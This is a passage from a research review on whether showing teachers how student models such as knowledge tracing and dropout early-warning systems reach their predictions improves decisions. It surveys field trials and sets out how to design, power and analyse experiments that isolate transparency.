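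Holstein, McLaren and Aleven first published a trial of the glasses in 2018, with 343 middle-school students in 18 classes taught by eight experienced mathematics teachers. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to one of three conditions. The teacher wore the full glasses, no glasses, or a reduced version that showed nothing from the student model but allowed the teacher to view any student's screen from a distance. Students took a test on linear equations before and after two lessons with the tutoring program. The analysis covers the 286 students who attended throughout.

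Students learned more when the teacher wore the full glasses than in either of the other conditions. The reduced version also helped, so part of the gain came from the glasses themselves rather than the student model. Tes (2018) reports that students whose teachers wore the reduced version were less likely to "game" the program, and quotes the researchers' suggestion that students may have worked harder because they knew the teacher was watching.

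With the full glasses, teachers also spent much more of their time with students who had done poorly on the first test, and these students improved more than similar students in the other conditions. Students with high initial scores did about equally well in all three conditions. Visits with the glasses averaged only about 24 seconds. Teachers often just asked a student to explain a step or offered some encouragement, so they could respond to an alert immediately.

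Teachers also interpreted the alerts using what they knew about the students. In one case, the glasses indicated that a seventh-grader might not be working. The model had detected the behaviour correctly but not the reason for it. The teacher thought the behaviour was out of character, asked how the student was feeling and learned that a relationship had just ended. The teacher offered the student the day off from mathematics.

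The trial tested whether information from a student model helps, not whether teachers need to see how the model produced it. The examples of recent errors were the closest feature to transparency. Teachers considered them very important and often used them to question the program's diagnosis, but nobody compared the same alerts with and without them. The trial was also short, and at least three of the eight teachers had too few classes to try all three conditions.

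A successor, Lumilo 2, is due to be tested in two classroom experiments in a project that runs until June 2027. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), one will compare live information with information that is not updated during the lesson, and the other will add recommendations about whom to help and how. The second experiment could measure how often teachers follow recommendations, but neither varies how transparent the model is. The project page lists no results.

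### Moving students on before mastery

Cognitive Tutor, an American mathematics program, uses a form of BKT to decide when a student has mastered the skills in a section and can move on. Teachers can overrule it by moving the student to another section. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Pane and Sales (2018) examined how often teachers did this, using records of 4,460 students in 18 high schools. The schools were in a two-year trial of the algebra version, which used software from around 2008 and had different students each year.

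| How work on a section ended | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student mastered every skill | 84.7% | 80.8% |
| Problems ran out and the program moved the student on | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| Teacher moved the student | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Student stopped using the program | 1.3% | 2.4% |

Teachers rarely intervened, but this does not necessarily mean they trusted the estimates. If a teacher did nothing, the program's decision stood. The typical student worked on about 40 sections a year, so a teacher with 25 students would have had about 1,000 decisions a year to review. The program also moved students on without mastery far more often than teachers did.

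When teachers intervened, they often had reasons unrelated to the accuracy of an estimate. In Texas, the share of sections that ended with a teacher moving the student rose from 3% to 14% in the second year, while it stayed below 1% in the other states combined. By then, Texas schools had switched almost entirely to customised versions of the course, and some teachers seem to have moved whole classes together. Michigan teachers moved nearly everyone out of certain sections. Elsewhere, teachers helped students who had fallen behind catch up. Most of these moves happened in the second half of the school year, possibly because state exams were approaching.

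Israni and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in these decisions was due to the school, the state, the unit of the course, the class and the individual student. Schools accounted for 30% in the first year and 43% in the second, while students accounted for only 3% and 1%. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because the paper gives the wrong formula for the unexplained variation (π/3 instead of π²/3). If the researchers used that formula, all the percentages are too high.

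A clearer display of the estimates probably would not have changed many of these decisions. A teacher who moves a class to exponents because the topic will be on the exam may accept that some students have not mastered the previous section.

Students whom a teacher moved at least once scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final test than classmates with similar initial scores and backgrounds. Teachers may have moved students who were already struggling in ways the first test did not measure. Israni and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured difference as important as the initial score could put the true effect anywhere between −0.29 and −0.01. The estimated effect varied between classes, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the effects follow a bell curve, moving students helped in about one class in five.

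Some of the moves may have been good decisions. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* warns that mastery thresholds can easily make students practise more than they need to. The algebra program as a whole raised test scores only in the second year, when teachers overruled it more often, but this does not show that overruling it helped. The records do not include what teachers looked at before moving a student, so they cannot show whether teachers who examined an estimate made better decisions than those who ignored it.

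### Early warnings based on simple rules

Schools also use student models that predict failure or dropout. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, tested one of the most transparent kinds in a randomised trial with 73 high schools in three Midwestern states. In the 2014/15 school year, 37 schools introduced the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System, and 36 continued with their usual methods. The system flags students according to fixed rules, for example if they miss at least 10% of instructional time. Staff can also use it to assign flagged students to extra help and follow their progress (THE Journal, *Study*, 2017).

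| Students after one year | Schools with the system | Other schools | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of instructional time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a low grade average (2.0 or less) | 17% | 19% | No |
| Received a suspension | 9% | 9% | No |
| Had too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

Absence and course failure fell, but it is unclear how. Nearly all the schools carried out little of the recommended seven-step process. They did not review data more often than the other schools or offer more or different kinds of help. But they were more likely to have a team responsible for students at risk, so the same help may have reached students who needed it more.

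Schools may also have concentrated on students close to a cut-off. A student whose absences fall from 10.5% to 9.5% no longer counts as chronically absent, although their attendance has barely changed. This is unlikely to explain all the results, because the average grade was also higher in schools with the system (2.98 compared with 2.87), and that difference was significant.

The rules were easy to understand, but the schools that received them also got a new tool and a recommended process, and were more likely to have a dedicated team, so the trial cannot show how much the readable rules contributed. A system that gave the same warnings without reasons might have worked just as well.

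### Machine-learned warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System that predicted whether middle-school students would graduate from high school on time. It combined several machine-learning methods, including random forests, and used more than 40 facts about each student and school. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a simple list that marked each student's name green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk.

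Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied the system's accuracy and its effect on graduation. About two-thirds of school districts logged in at least once a year. The main users were high-school counsellors, who used the predictions to decide which new students to attend to first. The predictions ranked students fairly well. Nearly 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate and under 70% of those rated high.

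To estimate the effect of the ratings, the researchers compared students who scored just above and just below a cut-off. These students had nearly identical model scores but received different colours, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off should be due to the colour. The estimated effect of a red rating instead of a yellow one was a 4.8 percentage point increase in the chance of graduating on time (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). For yellow instead of green, the estimated increase was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

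The ratings may therefore have helped, or they may have had no effect. The method measures only the effect of the colour on students near a cut-off. If counsellors gave the same extra attention to students rated yellow and red, the first comparison would show no difference even if the system helped both groups. But only about 11% of students received a red rating. If all of them gained 4.8 points, the state's graduation rate would rise by only about half a point.

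Nobody can trace the result to what staff did. The department advised schools to start with students rated red and offered training and an action guide. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

#### A readable number that misleads

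The system also estimated each student's probability of graduating as a score between 0 and 1. The scores put students in roughly the right order but were far too low. Around 80% of White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated, whereas a counsellor who took the score literally would have expected most of them not to. Non-White students with the same graduation rate had scores of about 0.6, so a school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached White students before non-White students who were equally at risk.

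Researchers found this error only by comparing the scores of thousands of students with their later outcomes. A teacher could not have found it by looking at one student's score, or even by following the calculation. In this case, publishing the system's accuracy for different groups would have been more useful than showing how it worked.

#### Targeting schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues argue that a much simpler method would have worked as well. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and average income. Among the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk, the on-time graduation rate was 61% for the full model and 68% for the simpler one. Both rates left plenty of room for improvement, so the researchers expect that the same effective help would produce about as many additional graduates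 in either group.

This method is easier to justify in public, since officials can explain that they are sending money to schools with low graduation rates. It is much less useful to a teacher, because every student in the same environment gets the same score. It also overlooks students who are struggling in successful schools. About 10% of the students in the test data were not rated high-risk by the simpler model, but the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The argument also assumes that help works equally well for every student who is not almost certain to graduate.

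### When a correct warning does not help

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised field experiment at a large Dutch university in which counsellors received a system's predictions of which first-year students were at risk. The predictions were accurate, but counselling informed by them neither reduced dropout nor improved academic performance. The researchers suggest that counsellors might also need feedback they can act on and recommendations for how to help.

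The effect of a warning system depends on several quantities multiplied together:

dropouts prevented = students flagged × share who would otherwise drop out × share whom staff can help × success rate of the help

Suppose a system flags 100 students, 60 of whom would drop out without help. A counsellor has time to see 20 of the 100, chosen at random, and the help keeps one in five potential dropouts enrolled. The system then prevents 100 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.4 dropouts. If a more accurate system flagged 100 students of whom 80 would otherwise drop out, it would prevent 3.2. Adding a second counsellor to the original system would prevent 4.8. If the only available help were a letter that made no difference, the system would prevent no dropouts, however accurate or transparent the model was.

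A good explanation could raise the success rate by helping the counsellor choose the right support. A student who misses classes because of a job needs different support from one who cannot follow the lectures. But explanations take time to read. If each student normally takes an hour and the explanation adds ten minutes, the counsellor can see only about 17 students in the time previously needed for 20. The support would have to become about one-sixth more effective to make up for this.

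In a study of school attendance by Canbolat, reported in Education Week (2024), a data system flagged students who missed 4% to 10% of class time, but attendance improved only among those with the highest rates of absence. Canbolat thinks staff may have had so many absent students that they concentrated on the worst cases. The study did not investigate the reason, and a follow-up was under way.

Teachers using Lumilo had an easier task than counsellors trying to prevent dropout. The teachers were already in the room, and many students needed only a few words to get going again. A student who may drop out next year could be struggling with money, illness or years of missed mathematics. This difference could explain why information from a student model improved learning in one trial but did not reduce dropout in the other, regardless of how much of the models the teachers and counsellors could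 see.

Figures from a single institution can make a warning system look more effective than it is. Eastern Washington University's *Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that students who engaged with its outreach were about 13 percentage points more likely to stay enrolled than those who did not, and counts this as 528 additional students retained over five years. But students who answer an adviser's message may already be more committed to staying, which could produce a gap in retention even if the outreach had no effect.

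### Comparing readable and opaque systems

The rule-based system in the Midwest reduced absence and course failure, while the effect of Wisconsin's machine-learned ratings is uncertain. The two cases differ in many ways besides transparency, so they do not establish that staff make better use of warnings they understand.

| | Rule-based system in the Midwest | Machine-learned system in Wisconsin |
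|---|---|---|
| Main users | Teams in high schools | Counsellors of students entering high school |
| Support | A seven-step process and a tool for assigning help | Optional training and an action guide |
| Outcome measured | Absence, grades and credits after one year | On-time graduation years later |
| Comparison | Schools that had not yet introduced the system | Students just across a cut-off in the same system |

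Any of these differences could have produced the contrast. Absence can fall within weeks, but a student has to pass many courses to graduate. Schools that volunteer for a trial may also have more time for at-risk students than schools that receive a list. The models' accuracy may differ, and staff can learn to ignore a system that is often wrong even if its reasons are clear. Collecting results from more places would not isolate the effect of readability if readable systems usually came with more training or counsellors.

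#### Student types in Argentina

Comparing two systems at the same institution avoids some of these differences. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics* (Paz, 2025) reports informal feedback on such a case at the National University of Tucumán. The CAPIRE project sorted engineering students into 13 types based on their background and first year and a half of study. Each type has a description and a suggested response, such as tutoring in difficult subjects or financial support.

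Paz showed example cases to academic advisers and department heads, and eight advisers and three heads commented. They recognised the types and compared them with their own informal categories, such as "chronic repeaters". Paz reports that this increased their trust and willingness to use the system. Advisers had found the results of earlier pilots with opaque models hard to interpret, and therefore hard to act on.

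The feedback concerns advisers' willingness to act, since they were not yet using the system the paper describes. The paper projects that about 20 more students would be retained per year, based on assumed benefits. Paz gives no details of the earlier pilots, so they may also have been less accurate or offered less advice on what to do. The advisers may have liked the suggested responses more than the readable types. They may also have trusted the types for confirming their existing beliefs, as in other studies of explanations.

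Readable descriptions can also be wrong. Paz's text describes one type of student, with a dropout rate of about 66%, as the youngest students, who had no job when they enrolled. A table in the same paper lists that type, under the same number and dropout rate, as older students who often work. An adviser who read the text might recommend a bridging course, while one who read the table might try to arrange classes around a job.

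The types cover only 847 of the 1,343 students. Paz trained a random forest on these students to assign future ones to a type, and it reached 94.9% accuracy on a test that also excluded students without a type. In use, it would have to put every student into one of the 13 categories, including the third or more who may not fit any of them. An adviser would see a clear description of the student's assigned category but not how the random forest chose it.

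### Field evidence from current AI tools

Recent classroom research has focused more on general AI assistants than on student models. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of studies of current tools, found no high-quality causal research on students in American schools and very little on teachers. Many of the available studies involved adults, were brief or took place in artificial conditions.

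From October to December 2025, ASSISTments piloted an AI assistant for teachers with a group of its active users. *Using AI to Close Learning Gaps* explains that a language model turns student data into a summary of 200 to 300 words, with common errors and suggested next steps, that teachers should be able to read in under 90 seconds. The developers checked whether the summaries matched the data, contained invented claims and gave enough detail to act on. The summaries address the problem of reading time, but the pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether teachers make better decisions with them.

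FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which students felt less motivated to learn when their teachers had access to an AI teaching assistant. Students whose teachers had been less effective before the trial also scored lower on final exams. The assistant was not a student model, so the trial is not evidence about mastery estimates. But teachers' approval of the tool would not have revealed the harm, which is a reason to measure effects on students as well as on teachers.

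## How to design a study that isolates transparency

A study isolates transparency when all its teachers receive the same predictions about the same learners and differ only in what they can see of the model's reasons. Replacing a transparent model with an opaque one changes other things too. Khalid and colleagues say that only the tracing model varied in their experiment with twelve teachers, but the accuracy of the predictions varied with it, from 70% to 81%, and so did the amount of information on the screen. Accuracy alone can affect attitudes. In the large randomised experiments of *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), people's trust in a model depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they saw in use.

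Comparing two complete models is still the right design for a school choosing between two products, because the school will get every feature of the product it chooses. But a developer cannot learn from this comparison whether displaying a model's reasons is worthwhile.

### Keeping the predictions the same

The easiest way to hold the predictions constant is to use one model and vary how much of it teachers can see. BKT is opaque to a teacher whose screen shows only the learner's chance of success on the next task. It becomes transparent if the screen also shows the mastery estimate and the slip and guess probabilities.

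*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used this approach in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that added up a few facts about each apartment. Some saw the formula and others saw only its result. Within each group, the formula used two facts for some participants and eight for others. The researchers gave the two formulas the same weights for the facts they shared, and chose ordinary apartments for which both produced the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in behaviour on these apartments had to come from how the model looked.

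People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in the model, but their estimates did not reflect this.

Researchers could compare BKT and DKT in the same way, by choosing learners for whom both models predict nearly the same chance of success. However, the models probably agree most often about learners who are easy to judge, so the results might not apply to those who are harder to judge.

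### Four versions of the screen

Suppose that researchers want to know whether seeing BKT's reasons helps teachers decide when a learner can stop practising. One learner has a mastery estimate of 0.4 and, with the slip and guess values used earlier, a 48% chance of success on the next task. Every teacher sees this learner's past answers and the 48%, and the researchers randomly assign each teacher one of four screens:

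- **Prediction only:** nothing else.
- **True explanation:** the mastery estimate, a graph of how each answer changed it, and the slip and guess probabilities.
- **Placebo:** a graph and text of the same size that add no information, such as a redrawn record of the learner's answers and a sentence stating that an algorithm calculated the prediction from them.
- **False explanation:** the same layout and mastery estimate as the true explanation, but with a reason the model did not use, such as slow answers, which BKT ignores.

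| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| True explanation and prediction only | The total effect of adding the explanation |
| Placebo and prediction only | The effect of having more on the screen, whatever its content |
| True explanation and placebo | The effect of the estimate and the reasons |
| True and false explanation | Whether it matters that the reasons are true |

Most studies make only the comparison in the top row. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most experiments compared explanations with no explanation, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that very few use placebos.

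#### Why a placebo is necessary

People may respond to the presence of a reason without considering its content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a classic experiment in which a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

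Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people without an explanation chose it. Four of the ten with a real explanation did, and so did four of the ten with a placebo, which said that the recommendation was best because the algorithm had calculated it. Trust ratings were also similar in those two groups. The groups were so small that even the difference between four and none could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 in Fisher's exact test). Still, without the placebo group, the whole effect would have seemed to come from the real explanation.

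A placebo explanation for teachers is hard to make because almost any display might help them. For example, a redrawn answer record could reveal a run of mistakes that a teacher had missed. Researchers can test whether a placebo helps by running a pilot in which teachers predict how the model's estimate will change after another wrong answer. Teachers who see the placebo should do no better than those who see only the model's prediction. The pilot should also check that the placebo takes about as long to read as the true explanation. Another learner's explanation would be a poor placebo because it could mention mistakes that the learner on the screen never made, giving teachers false information instead of none.

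*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also used a placebo to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having more text. The readers were language models standing in for people, and the presence of text, not its content, raised the confidence they reported. Because no people were tested, this result is not evidence about teachers.

#### What a false explanation can test

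If teachers rely on the model equally with true and false explanations, they are probably judging the explanations by how they sound. University teachers in an earlier interview study sometimes preferred a falsified chart, but they had no way to check it against the network. A fair test has to give teachers a way to detect false explanations. If the explanation on screen is slow answers, for example, teachers should be able to see response times in the learner's record.

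False explanations do not always increase reliance on an AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether a Eurovision song had won or lost, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not describe how the AI worked. People given these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people given none. A false explanation may therefore lead to less reliance than a placebo, which is a reason to include both in a study.

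False explanations also require researchers to deceive participants. The consent form in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) warned people that the study involved some deception and promised a full debriefing afterwards. Teachers need the same warning and debriefing, or they may take a false idea of BKT back to their classrooms.

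#### Separating the estimate from the reasons

The true explanation in this design gives teachers information about both the learner (the mastery estimate) and how the model works (the slip and guess probabilities). If teachers do better with the true explanation than with the placebo, either kind of information could be responsible.

With a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, BKT predicts a chance of success of 0.2 + 0.7L, where L is the mastery estimate. A teacher who knew this formula could calculate from a predicted 48% chance of success that L is 0.4. Few teachers will do this, so the estimate is new information for most of them. A fifth group that sees the estimate without the parameters or the graph would separate the effect of this information from the effect of the reasons.

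Lukassen and colleagues added information in steps for a similar purpose. They gave their language-model readers the figures behind a prediction, with or without a written account of those figures. They did not test the written account alone, because it would still have revealed the figures. Researchers would face the same problem in comparing a graph of mastery with a paragraph that describes it.

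A group without a model is also useful, because it shows whether the predictions help. In the apartment experiments, people with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one, but did worse on an unusual apartment that the model badly overpriced.

### Seeding errors

To measure over-reliance, researchers need cases in which the model is wrong. They can wait for natural errors, which may be few, or seed errors by including cases with wrong predictions and showing the same ones to every group.

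Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Their model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this estimate than people who could not, even though the formula should have helped them notice the error. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. The researchers think the visible formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

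The choice of errors to seed in a student model can determine the study's result. A teacher who sees the parameters can spot a guess probability that is too low, as in the earlier true-or-false example. The parameters don't help a teacher see that a learner did badly because of illness, but a note in the record might. A study that seeds only errors visible in the parameters therefore favours the transparent screen. A fairer study includes both kinds, along with some errors that nobody could detect, and reports the results for each separately. If teachers overrule the undetectable errors more often when they have an explanation, they have become more sceptical in general, not better at finding faults.

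The study also needs enough seeded errors to estimate how often each teacher accepts a wrong prediction. If a teacher accepts half of them, an estimate based on four errors has a standard error of 25 percentage points, and one based on ten has a standard error of 16. Ten errors in forty cases make the model 75% accurate, which is realistic for knowledge tracing. Twenty errors would make it 50% accurate, and teachers might rightly stop using it.

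Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues placed the unusual apartments at the end, since people trust a model less after seeing it fail. This order keeps that loss of trust from affecting earlier answers, but participants may be tired by the end, and the study cannot show how they behave after discovering an error. A study could instead place the model's errors at random and separately analyse the cases each teacher saw before the first error.

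### Recording the teacher's own judgement

Researchers can separate influence from agreement by recording the teacher's judgement before showing the prediction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which recorded participants' judgements first.

The study can then measure two kinds of reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was initially wrong switches to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was initially right resists wrong advice. In an invented example, a teacher makes 40 yes-or-no judgements and the model is right in 30 of them.

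| Teacher's first judgement | Model's advice | Cases | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 21 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 6 out of 9, or 67%, and relative self-reliance is 5 out of 7, or 71%. The teacher ends with 32 correct decisions, compared with 28 alone and 30 for the model. A teacher who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would get 37. Nobody could do that in practice, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a fairer benchmark, the result of optimally combining the information in the person's predictions and the AI's. The two reliance measures use only 16 of the 40 cases, so they need more cases than a simple count of correct decisions does.

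#### How recording a judgement changes behaviour

Asking for a first judgement can affect the final one. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for signs of disease in X-rays of dogs. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong, and rarely changed that diagnosis.

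Asking participants for their own estimate before showing them the model may even remove the effect that researchers want to study. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues collected price estimates this way, people who saw the model's formula were no longer worse than those who didn't at correcting the model's mistakes. Making their own estimate first may have led them to notice the unusual number of bathrooms.

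In a pilot, the same researchers asked people to estimate each apartment's price just before showing them the model's estimate. People who could see the two-fact formula soon gave first estimates closer to the model's, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments. The researchers then changed the order, collecting all the first estimates before anyone saw the model. A study with BKT would need to do the same, since teachers could learn to imitate its estimates.

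To check whether recording a first judgement changes how teachers respond to the explanation, a study can ask a random half of the teachers to record one and show the others the prediction at once, as they would see it in class. If the explanation has the same effect in both halves, recording a judgement probably did not distort that effect. Tests of understanding can also influence decisions, so teachers should take them after making all their decisions.

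### Simulated students, past records and live classes

The choice of students determines how well researchers can know the right decision, what risks they can take, and how realistic the teachers' decisions are.

Simulated students offer the most control. The program stores their true ability as a number, and it can reuse the same random draws so that two teachers who make the same choices see the same answers. This removes much of the luck that makes small studies unreliable. The weakness is that the programmed rules of learning can reward strange teaching. For Khalid and colleagues' simulated students, the best first task was one they would almost certainly fail. Repeating the study with different rules would show whether its result depends on them. Because no real learner can be harmed, researchers can use seeded errors and false explanations, as long as they tell the teachers afterwards.

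Researchers can use past records, which contain real learners' mistakes. They can show a teacher the first part of a record, ask whether the learner has mastered the skill, and compare the answer with the learner's result on a later test withheld from the model. This avoids the circularity of the XIA experiment, in which the reference values came from the same type of model as the advice. But a short test also measures mastery imperfectly, and expert opinion is not a safe substitute. Fogliato and colleagues based their correct answers on the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists, who agreed only weakly with one another on the X-rays in the study.

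Records also can't show what would have happened if the learner had done a different task, so they are suitable for testing judgements of mastery but not the choice of the next task. The teachers don't know the learners, either. The main ethical concern is privacy, so researchers must get permission to use the records and remove anything that identifies a learner. False explanations are still acceptable because the teachers' decisions affect nobody.

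Only live classes can show whether students learn more. Teachers there know their students, have little time and face the consequences of their decisions, but researchers control little except which teachers see which screen. Researchers should not deliberately introduce errors or give false reasons, since a wrong estimate could keep a child on work that is too easy or too hard. They can still compare a true explanation with a placebo or with the prediction alone, and give the other classes the explanation the following term. To study over-reliance, they can test students at the end of a unit and then examine how teachers responded to estimates that turned out to be wrong.

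Teachers in the same school may show each other their screens, which would weaken the comparison between the transparent and opaque models. Assigning whole schools to one model or the other avoids this but requires a much larger study.

### Order, feedback and preregistration

Each teacher can use one version of the screen or all of them. Using all of them makes the study more sensitive, because each teacher's responses can be compared across versions, but seeing one version can affect how a teacher responds to the next. A teacher who has learned BKT's guess probability from the true explanation still knows it when the prediction-only screen appears. Varying the order, as Khalid and colleagues did, spreads these effects across the versions but doesn't remove them if they are stronger in one order than another. It is safer to give each teacher only one type of explanation and show each teacher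 both right and wrong predictions.

Researchers also have to decide whether to tell teachers which predictions were right. Jones and colleagues gave people advice on reasoning questions from an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. With feedback after each question, people followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn which assistant to trust. A short study without feedback may underestimate how well teachers would adjust to a bad model over a term. One with instant feedback may overestimate it, because teachers usually have to wait for the next test. Testing teachers both with and without feedback would show whether seeing a model's reasons can make up for a lack of feedback.

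The preregistration should state the main outcome, the planned comparisons, the number of participants and the rules for excluding data, so that researchers cannot later choose whichever outcome is significant. Exclusion rules need particular care. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations of chess moves and removed 163 of 371 attempts at the test puzzles because they were incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes. If explanations affect who gives up, such a rule leaves different kinds of people in each group despite random assignment. It is better to score incomplete attempts as failures and analyse everyone.

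A preregistered prediction doesn't need to have a direction. Before their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that the versions would differ in how well people corrected mistakes, but not which would be better. After seeing the result, they registered a prediction about which would be better and tested it on 750 new people.

### How many teachers a study needs

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens advises researchers to decide on this effect first. They then choose the study's power, its chance of finding an effect of that size if it exists. Most aim for 80%, a convention Lakens considers poorly justified, since it means missing one such effect in five.

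For two separate groups, 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people per group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The exact figures are slightly higher because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from their data.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
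| 0.5 standard deviations | 64 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | about 394 |
| 0.09 standard deviations | about 1,940 |

The bottom row shows the average benefit that Haag found when people saw explanations as well as predictions, which only a very large study of teachers could detect. With four versions of the screen, even an effect of 0.5 requires 256 teachers. If the researchers test three comparisons and divide the 5% significance level between them to limit false positives, they need about 85 teachers per group, or 340 in total. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, but 20 of the 22 used novices, who are easier to recruit than teachers.

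A paired design, in which every teacher uses both versions, needs fewer people. Twelve teachers are enough to detect an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between each teacher's two scores. The design can detect smaller effects when the two scores correlate more strongly. If they correlate at 0.5, the detectable effect is about 0.9 standard deviations of the scores themselves. If they correlate at 0.8, it falls to about 0.57, which is still larger than the effect most explanations are likely to have.

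#### When whole classes take part

A study of learning usually assigns whole classes, because all the students in a class share a teacher. They also share lessons and classmates, so their results resemble one another, and 25 students in one class provide less information than 25 students from different classes. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in scores that lies between classes. The design effect is the factor by which it increases the number of students needed:

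design effect = 1 + (students per class − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 25 students per class and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. Detecting an effect of 0.5 then requires about 371 students per group instead of 64. That is 15 classes per group, or 30 classes and 750 students in total. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 92 classes per group. Detecting the 0.06 effect on learning from the earlier example, where each step halved the improvement, would require more than 900 classes per group.

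Adding students to each class provides little extra information. Under these assumptions, a class of 25 provides as much information as 4.3 independent students, and a class of 50 as much as 4.6. Researchers should spend their money on more classes or on a pretest. If the pretest explains half of the variation in final scores, both between and within classes, the study needs about half as many classes. If each teacher uses the same screen in several classes, those classes are not independent either, and the number of teachers becomes the main limit on the study's precision.

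### When a study finds no difference

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Shymanski and colleagues predicted that people would be equally satisfied with placebo and useful explanations of chess moves. They found no significant difference and counted the prediction as supported. But with 32 and 35 people in the two groups, the true difference had to be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Satisfaction with the placebo also did not differ significantly from satisfaction with no explanation, but there they had predicted a difference, and they concluded only that the data did not support it.

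To show that two versions are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. Lakens (2016) explains that researchers start by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as the smallest one that matters, rather than zero, and then check whether the data contradict this. The common procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. Both are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

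Suppose researchers decide beforehand that a difference of less than 5 percentage points in correct decisions would not matter. Suppose also that teachers' scores have a standard deviation of 13 points and that the group with explanations does 1 point better.

| Teachers per group | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −8.1 to 10.1 | No | Not shown |
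| 64 | −2.8 to 4.8 | No | Yes |

Both studies find the same small, nonsignificant difference, but only the larger one rules out a difference big enough to matter. Its result was somewhat lucky, because even if the two screens really were equal, the researchers would need about 116 teachers per group for an 80% chance of showing it. Showing equivalence takes slightly more people than detecting a difference of the same size. Showing equivalence within 0.5 standard deviations takes about 70 people per group, and within 0.2 about 430.

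The equivalence limits must reflect what matters to teachers and students, and researchers should preregister them, because anyone can show equivalence by setting the limits wide enough.

Lukassen and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this idea. They calculated the probability that the true effect was too small to matter, and required at least 95% before calling it negligible. In one comparison, adding explanations and other information made no significant difference to accuracy, but the probability that the effect was negligible was only 35%, so the result was inconclusive.

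### Which designs support which claims

Even a large, carefully controlled study supports only claims about what it measured. In the table, "screens" means the versions described above, and each "yes" applies only if the study has enough participants.

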